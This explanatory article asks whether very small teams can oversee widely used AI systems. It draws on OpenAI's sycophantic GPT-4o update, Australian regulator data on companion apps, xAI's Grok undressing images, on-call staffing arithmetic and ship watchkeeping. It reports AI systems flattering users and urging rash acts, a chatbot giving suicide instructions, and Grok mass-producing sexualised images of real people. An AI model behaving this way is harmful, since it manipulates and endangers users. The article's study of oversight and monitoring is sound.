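# Can very small teams adequately oversee widely used AI systems?

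## What overseeing an AI system involves and who does it

Oversight of an AI system is the human work of finding, judging and correcting harmful behaviour before and after the system's release. The system may be a general assistant such as ChatGPT, a companion app that plays a friend or romantic partner, or an agent that reads its owner's mail and does tasks on a computer. Many of these products are widely used, meaning that at least hundreds of thousands of people use them or that other companies have built them into their own software. Some widely used products have a very small oversight team, defined here as fewer than about ten people, however large the rest of the company is.

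### A bad update, from release to repair

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts the episode almost day by day and covers most of the jobs that oversight involves.

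The first is monitoring, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) defines as the systematic collection of data that lets an organisation detect an incident and work out its causes. Large providers automate much of this. Classifiers (small models that label text) screen prompts and replies in real time, slower ones re-examine what those flag, and others periodically check the logs. The rest of the data comes from user complaints. OpenAI's staff spent the weekend after the release watching usage data and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong.

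Complaints matter more for AI than for older kinds of online service. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Monitors missed 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, which people reported instead, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. The monitors also raised more false alarms for the AI services, 11.0% against 3.8%. Some of this is probably because the AI services were new, since nearly half were still in development or preview. Most of the serious incidents were slowdowns and failed deployments, and only 14.5% were faulty answers. But users often had to report faulty answers themselves, so the share of incidents reported by people could well be higher for harmful replies alone.

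The next step is triage, which means sorting incoming reports by whether they are valid and how urgent they are. A single thumbs-down is weak evidence of a fault, because the user may have disliked a correct answer. Someone has to notice that two hundred complaints describe the same fault, and that one of them comes from a person in danger. At Microsoft, triage also includes finding the team that owns the problem, which a company with seven employees doesn't have to do. Chen and colleagues found that many AI incidents there passed between teams before reaching the right one.

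Diagnosis is the search for the cause. OpenAI's early finding was that several changes that had looked good separately had combined badly. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and this new training signal weakened the older one that had limited flattery.

OpenAI was still working on that explanation after it had dealt with the harm. Dealing with the harm first is common and sensible. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, warns in its guidebook on AI incidents that finding a cause can take weeks. It therefore wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before release. The plan should name the people who will respond and the person who will decide.

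Making that decision is a separate job. It requires someone with the authority to withdraw a product that customers are using, possibly on thin evidence and on a Sunday night. OpenAI had such a person, and repair began within hours. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Microsoft engineers also tended to use rollbacks under time pressure, because they are quicker than fixing code. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Even so, AI incidents took longer to bring under control than other incidents, averaging 1.12 time units against 0.65 (Microsoft does not disclose the unit).

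The available repairs depend on who owns the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists a provider's options: retrain the model, return to an earlier version, restrict what an agent may do, or cut off a customer's access. A company that rents its model has fewer options. It can switch off the affected feature and contact the provider.

The last step is notifying users, and sometimes regulators or the police, of what happened. OpenAI published a first explanation within days and a longer one on 2 May, in which it admitted that it had never properly announced the update. For serious incidents the law may set a deadline, between two and fifteen days under the EU's AI Act, but someone still has to be available to meet it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry body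 of the largest developers, warns against assuming that a duty to report creates the capacity to respond.

### The two jobs before release

A safety review checks whether a model or feature is safe enough to release. In OpenAI's review, staff ran the candidate model through fixed sets of test questions, and poor results on some sets could block a launch. Experienced model designers also talked to it at length and judged how it behaved. The company then gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's.

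OpenAI launched the April update because its test scores looked good and trial users liked it, even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. No test measured sycophancy. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. It isn't clear that more reviewers would have helped, since some testers had already sensed the problem and OpenAI gave their doubts too little weight.

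The other job is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail so that its makers can fix weaknesses before others find them. Testers may look for wording that gets round a refusal, or pose as a distressed teenager and see what the chatbot recommends. In *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, calls it best practice to red-team every model in a service, but acknowledges that a provider may lack the skills, budget or staff to do so.

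No single oversight job removes the need for the others. Sidhu and colleagues point out that testing before release covers the failures testers can anticipate, but real use also produces unexpected ones.

### Three kinds of very small team

The first kind is a small company with a popular product. Nomi, which eSafety counts among the most popular companion services for Australian children, reported having seven staff, none of them dedicated to trust and safety (work on harmful use and harmful output). In such a firm, the person who reads a complaint may sit next to the founder, so decisions can be quick. But time is scarce, because the same few people also build and sell the product and answer billing questions.

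A large company can have a very small safety team too. At xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, the team in charge of preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025, according to two of the sources for The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. A team like this can borrow lawyers and engineers from the rest of the company, but it may not be able to stop a launch, and its workload grows as hundreds of other employees extend the product.

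The third kind maintains open-source software, which anyone may copy and change. These maintainers are often volunteers or have jobs elsewhere. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on the user's own device, began as one man's weekend project in November 2025 and had about 388,000 stars, or bookmarks, by late August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Its maintainers include a Red Hat engineer, the head of a small firm, and staff of a foundation set up around the project. Maintainers can publish a corrected version within the hour but cannot make anyone install it, so they have less power to stop a harm than a company that runs its model on its own servers.

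### How so few people came to serve so many

Until recently, a firm with seven employees could hardly have offered a conversational AI to the public, because it would have had to train the model itself. Now it can rent a finished model and pay by use, or download one for free. About two thirds of the models behind the companion service Nomi were unmodified commercial ones, and Chub AI, another companion service, ran entirely on models that volunteers had adapted and shared. eSafety notes that companies using other people's models may not know what data went into them, although they can still filter inputs and outputs. Companies can also rent computing power from cloud services, so when the number of users doubles, they can add machines without hiring anyone.

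AI has also taken over much of the programming. In *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026), practitioners report that three or four people were enough to design, build and deploy working systems when AI tools wrote most of the code. Sometimes one person is enough. 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal story, describes Ben Broca, who founded a company in December 2025 and within months had 10,000 paying customers and no employees. AI tools help write his code, answer customers and handle refunds. According to Stripe, a payments company cited in the same article, the number of one-person businesses on its platform earning over a million dollars doubled between 2023 and 2025.

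Broader data point the same way, with a qualification. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, studied about 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website for presenting new digital products. Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and by 2025 launches by single makers had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. Many of the solo products were one-off experiments, and teams became more dominant in the top ranks. But the study defines a team as two or more people, so a top-ranked product may still have a tiny staff. Teo (2026), in *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, cites research on more than 2,900 start-ups in which firms built around AI had smaller workforces and fewer layers of management, but adds that this does not prove small teams are always more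 productive.

### What counts as adequate

Oversight is adequate when people notice a harm, understand it well enough to contain it, and stop it in time. This must be possible at any hour, and whoever is on hand must have the authority to act. A full explanation of the harm can wait. How quickly people must act depends on the harm. ChatGPT's users had the sycophantic model, in whole or in part, from Thursday until about Tuesday, with a partial fix late on Sunday. That is a respectable response time for excessive flattery, but it would have been too late for anyone the chatbot encouraged in a rash decision on the Friday. The episode illustrates the work that oversight involves, but OpenAI did not say how many people worked on the problem, so we can't tell how few could have done it.

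A team can miss this standard for three reasons, only one of which is size. It may have too few people, so that a report sits unread all night. It may have enough people to read the report at once, but the reader has no power to switch anything off. Or the report may reach someone who could act but decides against it. *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025) describes a Nomi user who reported this behavior to the company, which answered that it did not want to censor its AI. Nomi is tiny, but its size did not stop the report from getting through. Large companies have been accused of the same failure. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covers suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police about the alleged attacker. OpenAI denies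 it. If the allegation is true, hiring more reviewers would not have helped, because the same executives could have overruled them too.

### Two views of the minimum

Some people hold that oversight requires a minimum number of staff, however talented they are, because some needs don't shrink with the company. Harm can occur at any hour, a reviewer should be someone other than the builder, and the jobs call for different skills. They also argue that automation creates additional work. eSafety argues that automated tools need constant checking, with human reviewers to verify their decisions and handle escalations and appeals. The Frontier Model Forum calls incident response resource-intensive and wants designated staff in proportion to the number and severity of expected incidents.

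The opposing view is that small teams decide faster, take responsibility for their mistakes and can automate the rest. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep teams small. In its model, each person added to a team creates β + γτ of coordination work, where β is the ordinary work of coordinating with one more colleague, τ is the factor by which AI agents multiply each person's output, and γ is the burden this extra output places on everyone else. As agents improve and τ rises, large teams spend more and more of their effort keeping up with one another, and five engineers with agents could then match fifty without them.

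The argument also has a moral side, because a separate safety department can lead everyone else to treat safety as that department's problem. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, defended its lack of one in February 2026 by saying that "everyone's job is safety", in an exchange reprinted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Owners of small firms also sometimes act on what they find. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* describes two friends who built a chatbot, came to think it was dangerous and closed it down without needing to persuade a committee.

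The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Musk that safety should be everyone's job, as should security and quality, but that companies still need people who do nothing else. His argument is stronger than Musk's, because making everyone responsible doesn't settle who is on call at night. The case for small teams is stronger when it rests on speed and automation, but the evidence for it comes largely from building software, where a team can choose its own pace, whereas overseers have to respond when things go wrong.

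In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt, without asking anyone, that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Fortune, 2025). Users spotted the line because xAI makes its prompts public, and the company removed it immediately. The incident supports both sides of the debate over small teams, since a larger organisation might have taken days to remove the line but might also have had a second person read the change before it went out.

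## AI products run with few or no safety staff

Companies seldom disclose how many people work on the safety of their AI products, but the Australian regulator eSafety required four of them to do so. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to the makers of the companion apps Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, asking how each had protected children between July and September of that year. eSafety published the answers in March 2026. They cover both staff numbers and safeguards, so we can check whether the companies with more staff did more to protect children.

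### Four companion apps

Character.AI reported 37 people working on trust and safety. Sixteen were moderators (eleven on contract), five were engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, and the remaining sixteen had other roles. Chai reported 6.5 people, including moderators and engineers, and the engineers spent at most 40% of their time on safety. Nomi and Chub AI had nobody whose job was safety.

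Each app runs on several models. Relevant models in the table are those eSafety would expect a company to check, which excludes models used only for jobs such as scoring other models' replies. The report counts cover the three months worldwide and include only reports the company confirmed as breaches of its own rules.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated, out of 7 employees | None dedicated |
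| Checks on users' prompts | All models | Two thirds of relevant models, counting one that a partner checks | Two thirds of models for child abuse material, half for self-harm and pornography | 56% of models for child abuse material, none for self-harm or pornography |
| Checks on what the models produce | All relevant models | All relevant models except one that a partner hosts | Some models | None |
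| Red-teaming | All models, regularly | All models, before release and afterwards | Some models | Some models |
| Directs users to help over self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Confirmed reports: child abuse material | 1,527 | 8 | 2 | 47 |
| Confirmed reports: self-harm | 642 | 28 | 2 | No rule against it |
| Confirmed reports: pornography | 3,164 | 504 | 0 | No rule against it |

The companies supplied these answers themselves, and eSafety did not test them. Some are hard to interpret. eSafety gives the share of Nomi's models without an output check for self-harm as 17% in its text but 83% in the caption to its chart. Chai told eSafety that a special model answered messages about self-harm with "resources and de-escalation", but eSafety lists Chai among the services that did not direct such users to help.

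The company with the most safety staff clearly had the most safeguards, but the link was weaker among companies with fewer staff. Chai, with 6.5 safety staff, and Nomi, with no dedicated safety staff, each left a third of their relevant models with no check on prompts for child abuse material. Chai did better than Nomi on red-teaming and on prompts about self-harm and pornography, so its staff probably made some difference, but less than the gap in staffing would suggest.

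Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, which eSafety considered a limited number for a service with so many users, and its protections also had gaps. Neither it nor the other three services had a robust way of telling children from adults. Character.AI did not suspend users whose prompts referred to child abuse material that was not already in databases of known images. It also did not notify the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, to which American services must report such material. Chub AI, which had no safety staff, said that it deleted accounts and alerted the authorities when it found abuse images in prompts, but it looked for them on only some of its models. Parents are also suing Character.AI over harm to their children, including the suicide of a 14-year-old, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’*.

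### How many users for each safety worker

Character.AI says it has 20 million monthly users, or about 540,000 for each of its 37 safety workers. CHAI, the company behind Chai, claimed over 10 million users in 2025, including 2 million daily users. That is about 1.5 million users, and 310,000 daily users, per safety worker. The two companies' ratios aren't comparable, because Character.AI reports monthly users and CHAI reports daily users.

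eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 offers one measure for all four apps. Five per cent of the children had used Character.AI at some time, 1% Chai, 0.4% Chub AI and 0.3% Nomi. In a population of about 2.5 million, those shares come to 125,000, 25,000, 10,000 and 7,500 children. Character.AI then had one safety worker for about 3,400 of these children and Chai one for about 3,800, which is nearly the same. If users per worker were what mattered, the two apps should have had similar safeguards, and they did not. One possible reason is that some of the work doesn't depend on the number of users. A company must check a model whether a thousand people use it or a million.

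Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff, though Nomi said its employees spent some of their time on safety. Musk has similarly claimed that safety is everyone's job at xAI, but this is more believable from Nomi, a company of seven that is hardly large enough for separate departments. Nomi also gave some evidence of this work, telling eSafety that thousands of beta testers had tried its own model and that it had held back models that failed red-teaming checks for self-harm.

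To match Character.AI's ratio on the survey measure, Nomi would need the equivalent of 2.2 full-time people, or about a third of the working time of all seven employees. eSafety does not say how much time they actually spent on safety, but a third seems a lot for people who also have to build the product and keep it running. The estimate is very rough because 0.3% of 1,950 children is about six children, and one or two more or fewer would change it a lot. By the same measure, Chub AI would need about three people.

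None of these companies could have had staff read the conversations. Chai's average session lasts 90 minutes, so its 2 million daily users produce at least 3 million hours of chat a day. Automatic filters have to screen the conversations instead, and the staff's job is to maintain the filters, which includes measuring how often they are wrong. The smallest companies had largely stopped measuring this or never begun. Chub AI had no error figures for any of its tools. Nomi said it had known the figures for some of its tools over a year earlier but no longer recorded them. Character.AI described regular measurement, including how much harmful material its filters missed and how many of their alarms were false. A filter can work for months without maintenance, so a busy team can drop this work without noticing any immediate effect.

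The report counts suggest that the small companies also heard much less from their users. Character.AI confirmed 5,333 reports over the three months, and Nomi confirmed four. Character.AI had about 17 times as many users as Nomi on the survey measure, but it confirmed more than 1,300 times as many reports. All 47 of Chub AI's confirmed reports came from trusted flaggers, outside specialists whose reports get priority, and all concerned drawings.

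Nomi's app is unlikely to have been eighty times safer per user. Its terms of service did not specifically forbid generating child abuse material or instructions for suicide, so fewer reports would have counted as violations. Its users can't share their characters, so other people can't see and report them, whereas Chai shows characters in a public feed. Nomi may also have overlooked or rejected reports that a larger team would have confirmed. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that a low number of confirmed reports is poor evidence that a product is safe.

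### xAI and the Grok images

The companion apps come from small companies. According to The Washington Post, xAI had hundreds of people labelling Grok's answers to improve them but only two or three on its AI safety team, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. In July 2025, xAI released its new flagship model, Grok 4, with no account of its safety testing, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025).

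In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, the social network it had merged with, letting anyone with an account use Grok to alter a photograph. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Enormous numbers of users then asked Grok to undress real women and children, and it posted the results publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. From this they estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

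The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. Its definition was wider, covering images of men and children as well as people in swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of 23,000. With only 101 cases, that estimate could be about a fifth too high or too low by chance. The newspaper's separate count, which used a stricter definition, also ran into the millions, and this support is useful because Musk has sued the group in the past.

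The number of images rose fourteenfold within days, faster than any company can hire. Looking at each image for five seconds would have required at least 28 people on duty around the clock, so two or three people could not have done it. But checking images one by one was never a sensible way to control this feature. xAI could have stopped most of the harm by restricting who could edit photographs of strangers, or by blocking requests to undress them.

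The company had plenty of warning. Someone who worked on Grok's image generator told The Washington Post that they had often seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied nine times out of ten. In June, a post on X about the problem drew more than 27 million views. Two sources said that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Those teams also had trouble finding out which part of xAI to contact, an organizational problem that larger teams would not have fixed.

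As the newspaper describes it, the small AI safety team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok, so it wasn't responsible for this kind of harm either. A few senior leaders in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behaviour had other important safety duties. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, and the flood of images began within weeks. Their departure may have slowed the response, but it can't have created the weakness, because users had already been exploiting it for half a year.

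X imposed its first restriction on 8 January, the ninth day of the surge, by limiting image generation to paying users. OpenAI, by comparison, had begun repairing its sycophantic model on the fourth day. Before X acted, Musk was posting about Grok's growing popularity and the computers xAI was adding to keep up. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. A day later, 29 of the 101 images of children in the sample were still publicly accessible.

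The fix was also incomplete. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, describes tests on 15 January in which a free account could still get revealing deepfakes from Grok fairly easily. The separate Grok app also kept undressing people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Musk had said that when hostile users trick Grok into something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately", but these users had asked for the images without using any tricks.

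After the scandal, xAI tried to recruit more people for its AI safety team, including engineers to build detectors for abuse and child-safety violations and a manager to deal with the police. More people left at the same time. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, was leaving, which brought departures to half of the twelve founders. A former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" (quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*). That is probably an exaggeration, since others had counted two or three safety staff, but it is consistent with those staff having little influence.

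### The engineer's lawsuit

Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leading position, sued xAI and its new parent, SpaceX, for wrongful dismissal in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, Ba, ignored this and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. He says that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

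Kim repeated the charge before the New York City Council in October 2026. He testified that he had warned Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had called AI safety useless because AI would kill everyone anyway (Kang 2026, *xAI Safety*). A SpaceX manager told the same hearing that she didn't know about the dismissal. So far this is one side's account. Kim has a financial interest in the case and now heads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on these risks.

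The dangers Kim describes are the ones that the team of two or three people was there to prevent. If his account is accurate, the team may have been small because the person in charge thought its work was pointless, rather than because nobody had got round to hiring. In that case, new recruits would have reported to the same person. Kim also says that Musk wanted the testing and Ba refused it, which suggests that the owner's attitude doesn't always decide the outcome and that one manager's opinion can be enough to stop the work of such a small team.

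### Too few people or too little interest

Small safety teams and weak safeguards appear together in these cases, but there are few cases. If safety staff made no difference, the companion company with 37 safety staff would still rank first of the four on safeguards, and the one with 6.5 second, about one time in twelve by chance. eSafety chose the four companies partly because Australian children use them, and xAI attracted reporters because something had gone badly wrong. A tiny company that handles its complaints well gets no press coverage and may never receive a notice from a regulator, so the public record probably makes small teams look worse than they are.

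A shortage of safety staff may not be the main reason a product lacks safeguards, because a company that cares little about safety will both hire few people for it and build few safeguards. Chai seems to have had enough money for more safety staff but preferred to spend it on computing power. In a press release, CHAI (2025) boasted of more than $30 million in yearly revenue with only 12 employees, all of them engineers. Later that year, with revenue at $40 million, it said it would use a new investment to double the computing power for each user.

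The amount of labour each missing safeguard would have needed helps distinguish the two explanations. Showing a helpline number when a user mentions suicide takes very little work, but three of the four apps didn't do it. After the period that eSafety asked about, Nomi gave every companion a hidden standing instruction to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. Seven people could have written that instruction at any time, so a shortage of staff is a poor explanation for its earlier absence.

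Chub AI's conduct is even harder to blame on headcount. Australians who searched for some of its companions saw a notice that the law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN" (software that hides a user's location). Adding that advice took more work than leaving it out. X restricted image generation to paying users, which is also the sort of change a few engineers can make quickly once a manager asks for it.

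Other gaps do seem to result from having too few staff. Red-teaming every model, measuring how often filters fail and reading users' reports carefully are all time-consuming, ongoing work, and Nomi and Chub AI were weak on the first two. Even a committed owner with six colleagues would struggle to do all three, so headcount probably does limit oversight, though we can't tell from these four companies where the limit is.

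The two explanations also overlap, because safety staff are often the people who make managers care. Managers at X received warnings about the image tools because the company still had safety teams. In a company with no safety staff, those warnings would have to come from someone whose main job is to ship the feature. But the warnings at X failed, and Kim says his did too.

The changes that followed eSafety's notices suggest that outside pressure can supply some of the missing interest. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians and removed open-ended chat for those under 18. Chai ended free access in Australia, Nomi promised further age checks, and Chub AI withdrew from the country. eSafety welcomed these changes but still criticised the companies for employing too few safety staff. It does not report any hiring by the four companies. Most of the changes restrict who can use the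 product, which is quicker than hiring people to supervise it and may be more realistic for a company of seven people.

A better test would follow one company whose safety staff shrank while everything else stayed the same. The nearest example is X before it had Grok. According to the Australian regulator's January 2024 report, X cut its trust and safety staff worldwide by about a third after Musk bought the company in October 2022. It cut the engineers on that staff by 80% and the moderators it employed directly by about half. X became 20% slower to respond to users' reports of hateful posts and 75% slower to respond to reports about direct messages.

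Cutting staff would be expected to slow replies, but X's new owner was also relaxing the rules and letting banned users return, which may have increased the number of reports. X's safety staff was also still far larger after the cuts than any team in this section, so its figures are evidence about shrinking a large operation. A team of three that loses one member may reply more slowly and, on some nights, have nobody to reply at all.

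## How many people it takes to cover every hour

A week has 168 hours, and a person on a standard contract works 40 of them. Keeping one post staffed by someone awake therefore takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. If holidays and sickness take seven weeks a year from each person, the figure becomes 4.2 × 52 ÷ 45, or about 4.9. So one post needs five people, or ten if two should be on duty together.

The number of people needed to cover every hour doesn't depend on the number of users, so the requirement is hardest on small companies. Filling one such post would take five of Nomi's seven employees, leaving two to build the product. A single overseer who keeps office hours covers 24% of the week and is away for 64 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning. OpenAI's staff recognised the problem with their sycophantic model on a Sunday, when such an overseer would have been away.

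### Google's rule for being on call

Software companies often avoid the cost of night staff with an on-call rotation, in which team members take turns being reachable for emergencies at any hour. The person on call may sleep or cook dinner but has to answer the phone and start work quickly. How small the team can be then depends on how much of each person's life this duty can reasonably take up.

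Google's *Being On-Call* puts the minimum team at eight people, based on the work of the company's site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running. They spend at least half their time on engineering projects and at most a quarter on call, which leaves up to a quarter for other operational work. Two of them are on call at any moment. The primary answers the alerts, and the secondary catches those the primary misses or takes the less urgent work. Filling two roles when each person can spend at most a quarter of their time on call takes 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 people. With week-long shifts, each is on call one week in four.

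A company with offices on opposite sides of the world can have each office cover its own daytime. Each office then fills two roles for half the day, which would take four people by arithmetic alone. Google asks for six, partly because it wants a critical mass of engineers at each site. A later chapter, Google's *On-Call*, puts the bare minimum at five people per site, or eight if there is only one site. It then adds one person per site in case someone is temporarily off the rota, which raises the minimum to six per site, or nine for a single site.

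The cap gives engineers time to fix the faults that cause alerts, which would otherwise keep waking people up. Night shifts are also bad for engineers' health, and a two-site rota avoids them. Google also worries about judgement under stress. A tired engineer who gets the same alert for the fourth time in a week will tend to assume that it came from someone else's system if the first three did. Even eight people are enough only if there are no more than two incidents in a twelve-hour shift, because each takes hours to deal with properly.

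The opposite danger is what Google calls operational underload. Engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the system, become too confident or not confident enough, and don't discover the gaps in their knowledge until something breaks. Google therefore wants everyone on call at least once or twice a quarter. A quarter has 13 weeks with two on-call roles each, so a rotation can have at most 26 people, or 13 if each takes two turns. Very small teams are far below that limit, but they can still get out of practice if their product seldom goes wrong. To keep staff in practice, Google has them act out recent incidents.

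All this comes from one company's experience, and no experiment supports the 25%. Google also developed the rule for outages, which are easier to recognise than a chatbot giving dangerous advice. Google says the approach may not suit everyone, and readers of the first chapter objected that their organisations were much smaller than Google. Small teams can still reduce the on-call burden. At the note-taking company Evernote, described in the later chapter, a small team wakes people only for urgent problems that affect users and leaves the rest until the next business day. Two related teams can also back each other up. If the person on call for each team is also the other team's secondary, each team has only one role to fill and could manage with four people.

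### What teams of one to eight can promise

The faster someone must respond, the less freedom they have while on call. According to Google, an engineer who must respond within five minutes has to stay within arm's reach of a charged, logged-in laptop, cannot travel, and must coordinate closely with the secondary on-call engineer at all times. An engineer with 30 minutes to respond can run a quick errand or make a short commute without arranging cover. If the team only has to respond during working hours, no one needs to be on call at night.

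The table applies Google's 25% limit to these promises. It assumes that a five-minute response needs a backup and that a 30-minute response doesn't.

| People on the rota | Share of time on call, no backup | Share of time on call, with a backup | Share if one person is ill | Fastest realistic promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Impossible | No cover | Working hours only |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100%, and no backup possible | 30 minutes for short periods, otherwise working hours |
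| 3 | 33% | 67% | 50%, or 100% with a backup | 30 minutes at all hours, but over the limit |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 25%, or 50% with a backup | 30 minutes at all hours, within the limit |
| 8 | 13% | 25% | 14%, or 29% with a backup | 5 minutes at all hours, within the limit |

A team needs at least five people to promise a 30-minute response at any hour and stay within Google's limit when someone is ill. Keeping one person awake at a desk at all hours also takes about five people, but only by coincidence.

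Absences are more common than illness alone would suggest. If each person is away for seven weeks a year and their absences don't overlap, a team of two is down to one person for 14 weeks. A team of eight has 56 weeks of absence a year, so somebody is nearly always away, which is a good reason for Google's ninth engineer. Losing someone permanently is worse, because most of Google's reliability teams expect a new hire to need three to nine months to get ready for on-call duty.

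Spreading a team across time zones helps its members sleep but doesn't reduce the total hours they have to cover. Two people twelve time zones apart would never have to be woken, but each would still be on call for 84 hours every week.

By this calculation, the two or three people on xAI's safety team could not have provided round-the-clock cover for long without help from colleagues. Nomi lacks safety staff, but if all seven employees took turns, each would be on call only 14% of the time, or 29% if every shift also had a backup. They would all need to know how to judge a report and withdraw a model, including any who don't normally work on the code. A company of seven therefore has enough people to respond to an emergency at night, but too few to keep someone awake to look for one.

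Small teams can work well when others support them. Google describes a team of seven in California, four of them new hires, that took over three services within about three months. Engineers from the previous team backed them up at first, and a sister team in London shared the services. A seven-person company has no sister team, so the example is only partly encouraging.

### Ships with two watchkeepers

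Merchant ships have operated with far fewer people covering every hour for decades. A ship at sea needs an officer on the bridge at all times, and many small cargo vessels in European waters have only two, the master and the chief officer. They usually work six hours on and six hours off. Each therefore stands watch for 168 ÷ 2 = 84 hours a week, more than twice a standard working week, not counting cargo work. Crews can sustain this at all only because they live on board and take their time off in long blocks ashore.

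The international labour rules in force at the time let countries choose between capping work at 72 hours a week and guaranteeing 77 hours of rest. Two-officer ships break the cap but can satisfy the guarantee, leaving each officer seven hours a week for cargo, inspections and paperwork. The rules also required one unbroken rest period of at least six hours. A six-hour break only just meets this minimum, and the officer must also eat and wash during it.

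The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch became worried by a run of very similar cases. Its *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* (2004) reviewed 65 collisions, groundings and near misses from 1994 to 2003 that the branch had already investigated. They involved merchant vessels of more than 500 gross tonnes that were under way without a pilot. A third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. Two thirds of the vessels in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout.

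MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Danio off Longstone* (2014) gives details of 23 grounded vessels. Eleven ran aground between midnight and six in the morning, nearly twice as many as expected if groundings were spread evenly over the day. Investigators thought fatigue had contributed to nine of those 11. Eight of the nine vessels had only two watchkeeping officers. On all eight, the officer on watch had no lookout with him and fell asleep while the autopilot steered, with no working alarm to wake him.

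The study counts only accidents, which is an obvious weakness. If most small coastal ships carried two officers, most tired officers who ran aground would come from such ships even if a third officer made no difference. A later European experiment, Project Horizon, partly addresses this. Its researchers put experienced seafarers through week-long simulated voyages and directly compared six hours on and six off with four on and eight off, the pattern that three officers can keep. Those on the six-hour pattern were sleepier. After a night watch, people took 50 minutes on average to fall asleep, which leaves about five hours of a six-hour break. This result fits the accident record, though simulated voyages can't show how many real accidents a third officer would prevent.

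MAIB concluded that ships over 500 tonnes should carry a master and at least two other watchkeeping officers, except on limited local work. With three people sharing the watches, each would work 56 hours of watches a week instead of 84. The British government took the proposal to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Opponents argued that ships could be manned safely without larger crews and that better training would do more good. Britain replied in the IMO's *Review of the Principles for Establishing the Safe Manning Levels of Ships* (2006) that training is of little use to an officer who is asleep. It also cited a Swedish study of 32 collisions and groundings, 84% of which happened between 11 p.m. and 8 a.m. The proposal did not win enough support from other countries.

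### The grounding of the Danio

The Danio, a cargo ship with a crew of six, ran onto the rocks of the Farne Islands at eight knots at 3.30 am on 16 March 2013. An alert officer could have seen the lighthouse for almost three hours beforehand. The chief officer had come on watch at 11 pm after up to four hours' sleep, and had probably dozed off within the first hour. Two days earlier he had worked 17 hours, because the ship was in port and he supervised the cargo on top of his two watches. The ship had called at ten ports in six weeks, so such days were frequent.

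His records showed 14 hours for that day. The crew entered their hours in a spreadsheet that turned red when the hours exceeded the limit, then changed the entries until the red went away. A regulator reading those records would have thought two officers were coping.

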